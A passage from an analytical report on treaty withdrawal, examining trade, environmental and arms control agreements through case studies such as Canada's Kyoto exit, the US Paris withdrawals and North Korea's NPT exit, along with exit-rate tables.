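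In Haftel and Thompson's data on investment treaties, a shift between left and right made renegotiation more likely, which is consistent with Gray and Kucik's result. New leaders may therefore be more likely to seek changes to an agreement's terms than to leave it. Large exceptions to these averages are still possible, such as the United States after its change of president in January 2025.

### Tariffs and exceptions instead of exit

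In April 2025 the United States announced tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from nearly every country, with much higher rates for some. For many goods, the new tariffs exceeded the maximum rates it had promised other WTO members. The administration justified the tariffs as a response to a national emergency. The United States stayed in the WTO, where China challenged the tariffs as a breach.

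In January 2026 the US administration moved to leave 66 international bodies, but not the WTO. It could raise tariffs without leaving, and while the US remained a member, other members still had to give American exporters the market access they had promised.

Weak enforcement makes this combination possible. A WTO member that wins a dispute may eventually retaliate with tariffs. But the organization's appeals body stopped functioning in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses a case can still appeal, and the ruling cannot take effect while the appeal is pending.

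Trade rules also let governments relieve pressure lawfully by restricting imports. Governments may impose anti-dumping duties when foreign companies export goods at unfairly low prices, and temporary safeguards when imports surge. They opened more than 2,900 anti-dumping investigations between 1995 and 2006. They can also invoke an exception for national security. The United States used a national security law to impose steel tariffs in 2018 and rejected a WTO panel's ruling against them in 2022. It raised the tariff on most foreign steel to 50 percent in 2025.

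Some restrictions are not substitutes for leaving a treaty. Many anti-dumping duties, for example, protect a single industry in a country whose government never considered leaving the WTO. Restrictions also outnumber exits in national investment policy. Governments adopted 62 measures restricting foreign investors in 2025, according to UNCTAD, but unilaterally terminated only three investment agreements. This comparison shows how often governments change policy while keeping their treaties. It doesn't measure how often they break them, because many of the measures were lawful.

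Investment treaties are harder to ignore than WTO rules, because a company can bring a claim without its government's help and may try to seize a losing state's assets abroad. This may help explain why states have ended hundreds of investment treaties while the WTO has kept its members. Enforcement is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the two kinds of treaty also differ in other ways, above all in what a state loses by leaving. The WTO's exit rate does not reflect the American tariffs, because the US remained a member in 2025.

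## Environmental treaties

Environmental treaties give each member a reason to leave, because a state that stops cutting its pollution saves money and still gets cleaner air from other states' cuts. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) notes that this temptation to free-ride is stronger in environmental cooperation than in trade or investment.

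Suppose 20 states each spend 10 units on cutting pollution, and each state's cuts are worth 1 unit to every one of the 20. Each state gains 20 units and spends 10, for a net gain of 10. A state that leaves spends nothing and still gains 19 units from the others' cuts. It ends up worse off than if it had stayed only if at least ten other states also leave.

Some treaties use trade rules to reduce the temptation to stay out or leave. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a study of 647 agreements, argues that such rules can lead companies in outside states to press their governments to join. Once their states had joined, these companies would presumably oppose leaving.

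Only 39 of the 454 environmental treaties in Schmidt's data had lost a member through unilateral exit by 2010. Specialists have had trouble naming examples. Morin (2019), in *Withdrawal from IEAs*, asked colleagues on a mailing list for cases, including "obscure bilateral" ones. The well-known cases he could list were Canada's exits from the Kyoto Protocol and the UN desertification convention, the US exit from the Paris Agreement and Japan's from the International Whaling Commission. The International Environmental Agreements Database is a fuller source. It counts each country's first and second withdrawals by year, according to the Quality of Government Institute's *International Environmental Agreements Database Project*, but these counts are not exit rates.

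### Do states value these treaties, or do the treaties ask little?

States may stay in environmental treaties because they value what the treaties achieve, or because membership requires almost nothing of them. Cases where a government dislikes a treaty's purpose but stays anyway help distinguish the two explanations.

Argentina under President Javier Milei is such a case. Ámbito's *COP31 de Turquía* says his government criticized the Paris Agreement early on and has denied climate change, yet Argentina remains a party. The research group Climate Action Tracker estimates that Argentina could meet its 2030 target with its current policies, largely because a recession has cut its emissions. A government that can choose its own target also has little need to leave. *Falta de ambición* (Avramow, 2026) reports that in November 2026, two years late, Argentina loosened its emissions limit to 375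 million tonnes for 2035.

The study by Peacock and colleagues offers broader evidence, but it covers signing treaties rather than staying in them. Its coefficients imply that each additional point on a 0-to-3 scale of specific environmental obligations more than triples the odds that a state signs. Provisions for sanctions or similar penalties cut the odds by about 85 percent. States seem willing to accept detailed obligations if the treaty doesn't penalize violations.

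The second explanation therefore has more support, but it can't account for every exit. If only cost mattered, states would leave demanding treaties and stay in lenient ones. Canada and Japan fit that pattern, but the United States left a treaty that let it set its own target.

| State and treaty | Notice given | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, Kyoto Protocol | December 15, 2011 | December 15, 2012 |
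| Japan, whaling convention | December 2018 | June 30, 2019 |
| United States, Paris Agreement | November 4, 2019 | November 4, 2020 |
| United States, Paris Agreement | January 27, 2025 | January 27, 2026 |
| United States, climate convention | February 27, 2026 | Due February 27, 2027 |

### Canada and the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions targets for industrialized countries. The Toronto Star's *Hitting Bottom* (2011) reports that Canada ratified it in 2002 and promised to cut its average emissions for 2008–2012 to 6 percent below their 1990 level. According to WGEA's audit report *Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act*, a 2007 Canadian law required the government to publish an annual plan for meeting the target, and the environment ministry published five.

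Canada's Conservative government never meant to meet the Kyoto target. The environment minister, Peter Kent, announced the withdrawal on December 12, 2011, and said that it "formalizes what we've said since 2006" (*Canada out of Kyoto*, Maclean's). He blamed the earlier Liberal government for joining without acting to cut emissions.

The one-year notice period explains the timing. China Daily (2011) reported that Canada had to notify the United Nations by the end of the year or remain liable for penalties. A notice sent in January 2012 would have taken effect in January 2013, after the target period had ended. The United Nations' *Canada* (2011) records that Canada sent its notice three days after Kent's announcement, so its withdrawal took effect 16 days before the period ended.

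Kent claimed that leaving saved C$14 billion in penalties. That is the government's own figure, and Maclean's referred readers to work by the economist Andrew Leach on the penalties Canada would really have faced if it had stayed.

Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol supports rising cost as a predictor of exit, although Canada was bearing little of the cost of compliance, and leaving spared it the consequences of having failed to comply. A change of government explains the timing less well, since the Conservatives waited five years to leave. Dissatisfaction with the treaty was not enough by itself to cause exit. Japan and Russia also refused to accept new Kyoto targets, according to Dawn's *Canada withdraws from Kyoto Protocol* (2011), but no other country had formally renounced the treaty by then.

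We can't tell from one exit how high the cost has to be before a state leaves. Kent also justified leaving on the grounds that the protocol would not work because it did not commit the United States or China to any cuts (IISD 2011). Canada stayed in the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parent treaty of Kyoto and Paris. The UN's climate chief, Christiana Figueres, said that the convention still obliged Canada to reduce its emissions (UN News, *Canada’s withdrawal from Kyoto Protocol regrettable*).

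### The United States and the Paris Agreement

The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016 under President Obama. President Trump announced in June 2017 that it would leave, but the agreement's three-year waiting period and one-year notice period delayed the exit until November 4, 2020, the day after the presidential election he lost. President Biden began the process of rejoining on his first day in office, and the United States became a party again on February 19, 2021, according to 21st Century Chronicle, 107 days after it left.

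Trump ordered a second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office in January 2025. The waiting period had restarted when the United States rejoined, but it ended in February 2024, so only the year's notice remained. The UN's notice, *United States of America* (2025), gives January 27, 2026, as the exit date.

The two periods together last as long as a presidential term. If a new president rejoins within weeks of taking office, the country can't lawfully leave again until about the end of the term, even if the president changes his mind. But the rule can't keep the country in for long if the next president wants to leave.

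The 2026 US exit from the Paris Agreement is the clearest support for a change of government as a predictor. Cost explains it poorly, because countries set their own pledges under the agreement. Trump could have stayed and replaced Biden's promise to cut emissions by 61 to 66 percent by 2035 with a weaker one. *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (2026), from the conservative outlet Newsmax, reports the White House's claim that the agreement had wasted taxpayers' money and stifled growth. But the administration had already stopped taking part before the exit took effect, closing the State Department's climate office and withholding US emissions data from the United Nations.

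American law made it easy to leave and return, because Congress did not have to approve any of the four moves. The Senate had unanimously approved the climate convention, and Obama and Biden relied on that approval to join Paris without another vote, according to WTOP News' *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026).

Both US exits from the Paris Agreement happened under the same president, so they can't show whether other Republicans would have left too. They are also weak evidence about other countries, where hostile governments such as Milei's in Argentina have stayed in. The agreement has had at most about 2,000 party-years since 2016, so two exits give an overall rate of roughly 0.1 percent a year, which understates the risk for the party most likely to leave. The US rate is 22 percent a year, based on two exits in about nine years of membership, but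 it reflects one president's decisions.

### The climate convention in late 2026

Trump's January 2026 memorandum targeted the UN climate convention, among others. Unlike for some of the other targets, the United States followed the announcement with a formal notice of withdrawal. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) records the notice on February 27, 2026, and it takes effect a year later. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) confirms that on November 17 the exit was still due in 2027. The United States had already left the Paris Agreement by then, but it remained a party to the convention and could still revoke its notice.

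E&E News' *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty* calls the US exit unprecedented. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Illegally Quits World’s Bedrock Climate Treaty* (2026), a campaign group's press release, calls it illegal, though the United Nations circulated the withdrawal notice with an effective date. The exit may make it harder for the US to rejoin the Paris Agreement, because Obama and Biden based their authority to join on US membership in the climate treaty, which the exit would end.

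André Corrêa do Lago, the Brazilian diplomat who presided over the 2025 climate summit, said on November 12, 2026, that no other country had left the Paris Agreement after the United States or asked to leave the convention (Folha de Pernambuco's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago*). He had an interest in presenting the treaties as strong, but treaty membership is public and easy to check.

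This is some evidence against contagion. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild estimated that the odds of a member leaving an international organization rise 21-fold after the largest economy leaves. If each of 190 remaining Paris parties then had a 0.9 percent chance of leaving within a year, the chance that all of them stayed would be only 18 percent. The comparison is rough, because they also found that members of large organizations are less likely to leave. The remaining members also have less reason to resent a state that has stopped contributing when the treaty requires little.

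The states that stay in a treaty do not necessarily make up for the absence of one that leaves. Nevitt (2026), in *COP31 and the U.S. Retreat from Global Climate Leadership*, expected observers to judge the November summit mainly by who took over the leadership role that the United States had left.

Repeated withdrawal also makes rejoining less valuable. Democratic politicians at the summit promised that the United States would rejoin the Paris Agreement. One of them, Representative Yassamin Ansari, recalled that her party had told other countries Trump's first term was an aberration, only for voters to elect him again (Business Standard's *US Democrats raise hopes of climate comeback at COP31 despite Trump stance*). A country that expects the United States to leave again within a few years has less reason to match new American promises.

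### Japan and the International Whaling Commission

Japan tried for more than three decades to lift the International Whaling Commission's 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling. The whaling convention requires a three-quarters majority to change such limits. In September 2018 the members rejected Japan's final proposal by 41 votes to 27, and Japan announced its exit that December. It resumed commercial whaling in its own waters in July 2019.

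Japan gave up its Antarctic whale hunts when it left the International Whaling Commission. As a member, it had conducted them under an exception for scientific research. Whaling had supporters in the governing party and in coastal towns, but no change of government prompted the decision to leave. Shinzo Abe had been prime minister since 2012.

The case fits von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's account of exit as a last resort for a state whose preferences differ from those of other members. Differing preferences help identify which states might leave, but not when. Canada left in the year of the moratorium, while Japan stayed for another 36 years. Norway also wanted to hunt whales, but it had filed a formal objection that exempted it from the moratorium, and it remained a member. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recommend flexible rules of this kind to release pressure before states leave.

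Because those rules allow exemptions, the moratorium protects fewer whales. We also cannot separate the effect of Japan's unusual preferences on its exit from that of the failed vote, because the same disagreement produced both.

States take a risk when they join an institution that can later change its rules. Morin, Tremblay-Auger and Peacock (2021), in *Design Trade-Offs Under Power Asymmetry*, study this problem in environmental agreements that set up a regular conference of the parties. Powerful states struggle to make credible commitments to weaker ones about how they will behave at these conferences, and withdrawal clauses are one way to manage the uncertainty.

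### Longer notice periods and the decision to join

Peacock and colleagues tested whether withdrawal clauses affect which environmental agreements states sign. They recorded the notice periods in 619 agreements concluded between 1994 and 2014, then modeled states' signatures from 2004 to 2014. The model accounts for each agreement's popularity, subject, obligations and enforcement, among other things. The table shows the coefficients from the model's two main versions, converted to odds ratios.

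| Notice period | Share of agreements | Odds of signing, relative to 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| More than 12 months | About 2% | 7.6 to 10.7 |
| Exactly 12 months | About 34% | 1 |
| Less than 12 months | Just over 25% | 0.14 to 0.16 |
| None stated | About 36% | 0.45 to 0.57 |

The result fits the theory that states prefer agreements their partners can't leave suddenly. But it is based on only about 12 agreements (2 percent of 619), so a few popular ones could produce a large effect. In data for 1994–2004, long notice periods went with fewer signatures. Peacock and colleagues infer that the effect changed over time, but an estimate based on so few agreements might also be unstable. The finding that short notice periods go with fewer signatures is based on a much larger group of agreements.

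States were also more likely to sign an agreement if its notice period matched those in treaties they had already signed. The odds of signing were about twice as high for a state that had signed four agreements with the same notice period as for a state that had signed one. Peacock and colleagues suggest that government lawyers favor clauses they know, even when another design would suit the problem better.

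None of this measures withdrawal. A long notice period could make membership more attractive without making members less likely to leave, and it could attract doubtful states that leave later. To test its effect on exit, researchers would need to compare exit rates between agreements with long and short notice periods. If the 12 or so long-notice agreements had 20 members each for ten years, they would provide 2,400 party-years, with about one expected withdrawal at a yearly exit rate of 0.05 percent.

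## Arms control treaties

Arms control treaties restrict weapons that a state might need to defend itself, so staying in one can be dangerous if a rival cheats or leaves. Schmidt argues that an exit from a security treaty harms the remaining members directly, whereas the harm from leaving an environmental treaty is spread over many states and years. Yet security treaties had the lowest share of first unilateral exits in his data, nine among 244 treaties. His data cover only multilateral treaties, so they exclude the bilateral treaties that contained the main nuclear limits on the United States and the Soviet Union.

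### Treaties between the United States and Russia

None of the five treaties in this table is still in force.

| Treaty | What it limited | In force | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Defenses against long-range missiles | Oct. 3, 1972 – June 13, 2002 | 29.7 | US withdrawal |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | June 1, 1988 – Aug. 2, 2019 | 31.2 | US withdrawal |
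| START I | Long-range nuclear forces | Dec. 5, 1994 – Dec. 5, 2009 | 15.0 | Expiry |
| SORT | Deployed long-range warheads | June 1, 2003 – Feb. 5, 2011 | 7.7 | Replacement by New START |
| New START | Deployed long-range warheads, missiles and bombers | Feb. 5, 2011 – Feb. 5, 2026 | 15.0 | Expiry |

A treaty counts as ending by withdrawal if one party gave notice under the withdrawal clause and the notice took effect, by expiry if its term ran out, and by replacement if a later treaty ended it. Time runs from entry into force, and each treaty counts as having two parties, the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. The count excludes other former Soviet republics that took on duties under some of these treaties. It also excludes suspensions, such as Russia's suspension of New START in 2023.

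Two withdrawals in 98.6 treaty-years give a rate of 2.0 percent per treaty-year, or 1.0 percent per party-year. So few events can't give a precise estimate. If withdrawals are independent and occur at a constant rate, the 95 percent interval is 0.12 to 3.7 percent per party-year. At the estimated rate, a new treaty between the same two states would have an 18 percent chance of ending by withdrawal within ten years, with a 95 percent interval of 2 to 53 percent.

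The withdrawal rate also understates how often these treaties end. Counting all five endings, the rate is 5.1 percent per treaty-year. Both withdrawals were from treaties of unlimited duration, while the other three treaties had fixed terms. With so few cases this could easily be chance, but a government that dislikes a fixed-term treaty has less reason to withdraw because it can wait for the treaty to expire. The unlimited treaties still lasted about 30 years each, twice as long as any of the others.

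### The ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty rested on the idea that a country with a nationwide missile defense might risk striking first, and that its rival would build more missiles to get through it. A 1974 amendment limited each side to 100 interceptors at one site.

On December 13, 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks, the United States gave Russia six months' notice that it would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty's supreme-interests clause required the United States to describe the extraordinary events behind its decision. It wrote that other states and non-state groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction, that some had shown they were willing to attack the United States, and that several countries were developing long-range missiles.

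The United States faced a new threat from a country outside the treaty. North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, and the treaty barred the United States from defending its whole territory against North Korea as well as Russia. Technology had also changed. In 1999 a prototype of the interceptor planned for a national defense hit a mock warhead in space for the first time, which made a small system look possible, though later tests had mixed results.

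The withdrawal was not a response to a breach. The Soviet Union had broken the treaty earlier, in the 1980s, by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The United States protested for years but stayed in the treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

The change of president best explains the timing. President Clinton faced the same North Korean missiles and had much the same technology, but in September 2000 he left the decision on deployment to his successor. George W. Bush had campaigned for missile defense, and he gave notice eleven months after taking office. The September 11 attacks may have made withdrawal politically easier, but his administration had been trying to get out of the treaty's limits since the spring.

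Russian President Vladimir Putin called the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after it took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a nuclear treaty that had never entered into force. The pending withdrawal had not stopped the two governments from signing another arms treaty, SORT, a few weeks earlier.

### The INF Treaty

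The two sides destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under the INF Treaty by 1991. In July 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. Russia denied this and made its own accusations, including that American missile-defense launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles.

President Trump said in October 2018 that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. That December his secretary of state gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. The United States gave formal notice on February 2, 2019, citing Russia's breach, and its withdrawal took effect six months later. The NATO allies endorsed the accusation.

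The breach alone cannot explain the timing, because the United States had stayed in the treaty for more than four years after making the accusation public. By then China, which was never a party, had built a large force of medium-range missiles. The American commander in the Pacific told Congress in 2017 that the treaty would have banned more than 90 percent of China's land-based missiles, and Trump mentioned China when he announced the exit. Trump also had a new national security adviser, John Bolton, who had argued for leaving since 2011.

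The technology was mostly old, since both countries had built missiles of this kind in the 1980s. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after the treaty ended.

### Multilateral treaties

The next table covers seven multilateral treaties and counts exits through November 2026. The party-years are estimates based on how each treaty's membership grew. A 10 percent error in them would not change any of the comparisons that follow.

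| Treaty | In force since | Parties | Completed exits | Party-years | Exits per party-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1970 | 190 | 1 | 9,000 | 0.01% |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | About 190 | 0 | 7,200 | 0 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | 1992 | 29 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | 193 | 0 | 5,200 | 0 |
| Mine Ban Convention | 1999 | 162 | 5 | 4,200 | 0.12% |
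| Open Skies | 2002 | 32 | 2 | 800 | 0.25% |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 2010 | 112 | 1 | 1,600 | 0.06% |
| All seven | | | 10 | 29,000 | 0.03% |

Sources count treaty members differently. Asia Business Daily's *Today Marks 20 Years Since North Korea's NPT Withdrawal* gives 191 members for the NPT, still including North Korea. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) refers to 124 member countries of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, but 12 of them have signed without ratifying, according to Vanguardia's *Revela informe que las muertes por bombas de racimo se triplicaron*.

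The combined rate of 0.03 percent matches the estimate for unilateral exits from Schmidt's data on treaties on all subjects. If the ten exits had been independent, the interval would be about 0.02 to 0.06 percent, but five of them were responses to one war, and the two from Open Skies are linked.

The United States gave notice on May 22, 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, accusing Russia of violating it by limiting observation flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. The exit took effect that November, after President Trump lost the election but before Joe Biden took office. Biden chose not to rejoin. Russia gave notice in June 2021 and left in December. It argued that the American exit had upset the balance, since US allies could still fly over Russia and might share what they saw with the United States. The treaty still has 32 members, but they can no longer use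 it to observe Russian and American forces, the ones they had most wanted to watch.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe capped tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy weapons. Russia completed its withdrawal in November 2023, and NATO's members then stopped applying the limits. Russia is the only one of the treaty's thirty parties to have formally withdrawn.

### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

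The NPT forbids its members to acquire nuclear weapons, except for the five states that had tested one before 1967. North Korea joined in 1985. As *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Kirgis, 2003) explains, the treaty required the country to accept safeguards, meaning inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It accepted them only in 1992. KCNA, the state news agency, later said that North Korea's assembly had approved the inspections on the premise that no NPT member would deploy nuclear weapons on the Korean peninsula.

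North Korea has twice given notice that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It first did so in March 1993, soon after the IAEA demanded access to two sites that the agency suspected of holding nuclear waste. The treaty requires three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council. North Korea suspended the withdrawal just before it was due to take effect, after reaching an agreement with the United States. In a further deal in 1994, it froze its reactors in return for fuel oil and other energy aid.

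That deal collapsed in late 2002. The United States accused North Korea of running a secret program to enrich uranium, and the oil shipments stopped. According to a chronology by the Acronym Institute, North Korea said on December 12 that it would lift the freeze, which it had accepted on the premise that it would receive 500,000 tons of oil a year. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* reports that North Korea ordered the inspectors out on December 27 and that they left four days later.

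On January 10, 2003, North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It argued that it owed no further notice because its 1993 notice had been one day short of completion, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea’s Withdrawal From the NPT*. That claim is doubtful, because the treaty has no provision for suspending a notice and resuming it a decade later. But a fresh notice would only have delayed the exit until April, and the other parties have never agreed on whether North Korea is still a member.

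North Korea cited American hostility as its reason for withdrawing from the NPT. In Atomic Archive's *Text of North Korea’s Statement on NPT Withdrawal*, the government also blames two IAEA resolutions against it, which it says the United States instigated. Its UN ambassador told reporters that the country had no intention of making nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2003). North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

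The threat may have looked worse to North Korea, since President Bush had named it as part of an "axis of evil" a year before it left. Each side accused the other of breaking the 1994 deal. But the IAEA had found North Korea in violation of its safeguards duties in 1993, so in this case the state that left was itself under accusation, and leaving took it out of the inspection system that had found the violation.

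New leadership was a factor only on the American side, where Bush was more skeptical of the 1994 deal than Clinton had been; Kim Jong Il had led North Korea since 1994. Nuclear weapons were an old technology that North Korea had only recently become able to build, and its spent reactor fuel contained enough plutonium for several bombs.

Bargaining is another possible motive. RFE/RL described the announcement at the time as part of a familiar pattern, because the first notice had won energy concessions. A state can intend both to leave and to bargain, since it gains from the weapons whether or not it receives a better offer.

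Iran could become the second state to leave the NPT. The United States and Israel have been striking the country since February 28, 2026. Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* reports that an Iranian member of parliament said in early October that withdrawal was on the agenda, but that the foreign ministry said Iran would follow its obligations as long as it remained a member. On November 23 the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that withdrawal bills were registered in parliament, which was ready to pass one if the country's leaders decided to leave. Notice given that day would not have taken effect until late February 2027.

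### The Mine Ban Convention

The Mine Ban Convention forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. No state left it for more than 25 years. *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (Liang, 2025) reports that on March 18, 2025, the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving because threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown. Finland then did the same.

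| State | Notice | Took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Finland | July 10, 2025 | January 10, 2026 |
| Poland | August 20, 2025 | February 20, 2026 |

The Baltic states coordinated their withdrawals closely. Lithuania's president signed the country's instrument of withdrawal on May 21 and Latvia's foreign minister signed Latvia's on June 12, but both withdrawals took effect on the same day as Estonia's. They are still counted here as unilateral exits because the other parties remained bound.

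Estonia gave the fullest reasons. In the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), its government described Russia's war against Ukraine as an existential threat to neighboring states and said that mines could slow an invading army if combined with other weapons. Its foreign minister said that Estonia should not accept weapons limits that its adversary ignores, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Estonia notifies UN of withdrawal from Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). Finland said in its notice, circulated in the United Nations' *Finland* (2025), that it wanted to reintroduce mines to be ready for a long, large-scale war.

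A changed threat explains these exits well. Breach by another party does not explain them, because Russia never joined the convention and so could not breach it. No new technology was involved, though the war in Ukraine had shown that minefields still stop armies. New leadership is a poor explanation because five governments with different politics acted within a few months. Lithuania's exit from the cluster munitions convention began under a center-right government in 2024, and its exit from the mine ban began under a center-left one in 2025.

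The convention's rules gave these states a reason to hurry. An exit takes effect after six months, but if the departing state is then at war, it remains bound until the war ends. A government that fears invasion therefore has to leave while still at peace. Ukraine did not leave in time, and it claims to have suspended the convention for the duration of the war. Landmine Monitor (2025), an annual report by campaigners for the ban, calls the suspension unlawful under the treaty.

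The clause was meant to keep the ban in place when states most want to break it. Ukraine is still legally bound by the ban, but the clause has not secured its compliance. The clause may also have led Ukraine's neighbors to withdraw earlier, though they could have had the same fears whatever the clause said.

The Ottawa Treaty's record gave little warning of the recent withdrawals. By the end of 2024 the treaty had about 3,900 party-years without an exit. Even the highest exit rate reasonably consistent with that record, about 0.08 percent per party per year, implied one exit every seven or eight years, but five states then left within two months. Meanwhile, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025 and Lebanon in 2026, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) put the membership at 162 in early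 December.

Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. It gave notice on September 6, 2024, and the exit took effect six months later. The president of the convention's annual meeting said that no state had ever before denounced a humanitarian disarmament treaty (Convention on Cluster Munitions, *Statement of the President of the 12MSP on Lithuania’s Deposit of Instrument*, 2024). Lithuania explained that it had signed in 2008 in the hope that the rest of the region would follow (United Nations, *Lithuania*, 2024). Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland never joined, and neither did Russia.

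In all four cases, the departing government cited a worse threat or another state's conduct. These statements are weaker evidence of motive than they seem, because the withdrawal clauses require governments to give reasons, and the supreme-interests clause specifies what kind. A government that left mainly because its new president disliked the treaty would give much the same reasons. Governments can less easily tailor the date of an exit. Both American exits followed a change of president, after an earlier administration had faced much the same facts and stayed. North Korea left in the middle of a crisis, and the states near Russia left with a war next door, all without a recent change of leader.

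### Rivals leave, bystanders stay

States withdrew from two-party treaties at a rate of about 1 percent per party-year, roughly thirty times the 0.03 percent rate for multilateral treaties. The intervals for the two rates do not overlap.

Most of the gap comes from which states are parties. Almost every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention would have no chemical weapons even if the treaty did not exist. Such a state gains nothing by leaving because it gave up nothing to be a member, but each year it stays adds to the denominator of the withdrawal rate.

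The United States and Russia can serve as a check, since both also joined five of the seven multilateral treaties. They account for three of the ten exits but only about 380 of the 29,000 party-years:

| Parties | Exits | Party-years | Exits per party-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia, two-party treaties | 2 | 197 | 1.0% |
| United States and Russia, multilateral treaties | 3 | 380 | 0.8% |
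| All other parties, multilateral treaties | 7 | 28,600 | 0.02% |

The two rivals left multilateral treaties almost as often as two-party ones. The number of parties therefore probably does not explain why the two-party treaties are fragile, although five exits are too few to be sure.

Powerful states, too, stay in treaties that place little burden on them or restrict their rivals more than themselves. These two states' three multilateral exits were all from the two European treaties, which limited their armies or exposed them to observation. They have never left the NPT, which lets them keep nuclear weapons but bars nearly every other state from having them.

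The Mine Ban Convention shows the same division among smaller states. Six NATO members that border Russia belonged to it in 2024. Five of them left, and Norway stayed. No other member has left.

Selection widens the gap further, because the states most likely to leave a treaty often never join it and so cannot appear among its exits. The United States, China and Russia never joined the Mine Ban Convention, according to ICDS (2026), a defense research center in Estonia. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and all three built nuclear weapons. Vanguardia reports that campaigners against cluster munitions found that at least five countries used them in 2025 and 2026, none of which had signed the ban.

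The average exit rate for a large treaty is therefore a poor predictor for a small one between rivals. Suppose a treaty has 190 parties, of which 186 have no use for the banned weapon and never leave. Each of the other four has a 2 percent chance of leaving every year, so the average rate is 0.04 percent a year. Applying that average to a new treaty among only those four would give a 3 percent chance of losing at least one member within 20 years, when the real chance would be 80 percent.

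A state's exit also affects its rivals more than it affects other members. Russia followed the United States out of Open Skies within about a year, while the other 32 members stayed. A state that stays after its rival leaves is still bound by the treaty's limits but gets nothing in return. This cannot happen in a two-party treaty, because one exit ends the treaty for both.

### Secret breach

The Biological Weapons Convention has no recorded exits, but the Soviet Union's secret breach of it was perhaps the largest of any arms control treaty. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union ratified it in 1975 and was one of the three governments that kept its records. By then it had begun to expand its weapons research behind a civilian front organization, Biopreparat, and the program went on to employ tens of thousands of people. In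 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat.

A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons program, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. The program had violated the Biological Weapons Convention since the treaty took effect in 1975, but a count of withdrawals misses those 17 years of violation because the country remained a member.

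The Soviet Union had little reason to leave the Biological Weapons Convention openly. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, and a Soviet withdrawal would have given it a reason to start again. The Soviet Union also had little need for the legal protections that Helfer sees in a lawful exit, because the convention had no inspectors to find a violation.

The NPT has inspectors, so its violations can be roughly compared with its exits. The IAEA's board has found six countries in violation of their safeguards duties: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Only North Korea left the treaty. The rate of findings is about 0.07 percent per party-year, six times the rate of exit. These findings include only what inspectors discovered or governments confessed. The violations varied in gravity, from Romania's small experiments under its former dictator to Iraq's attempt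 to build a bomb.

Other treaties also have members in breach. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and international investigators later held its air force responsible for several chemical attacks. Ukraine is using and producing anti-personnel mines while still a party to the treaty that bans them, according to a Landmine Monitor report covered by Boursorama, though it does so openly and in response to an invasion.

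Counting withdrawals can also attribute a treaty's end to the wrong state. The table lists the INF Treaty as an American withdrawal. If the United States was right to accuse Russia of violating the treaty, Russia had stopped complying at least five years earlier and would have kept benefiting from American restraint for as long as the United States stayed in.

Inspections can lead a state that is secretly violating a treaty to withdraw openly, as they did with North Korea. It first gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty when the IAEA demanded access to sites it wanted to keep closed. A treaty with strong inspections may therefore have more formal withdrawals than one with none, even if its members comply better.

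## Military alliances

States have withdrawn from arms control treaties too rarely for a proper statistical test. Military alliances are also security agreements, and states have formed and ended hundreds of them, so researchers can estimate how shifts in power and changes of government affect the chance that a security commitment ends early.

### The alliance data

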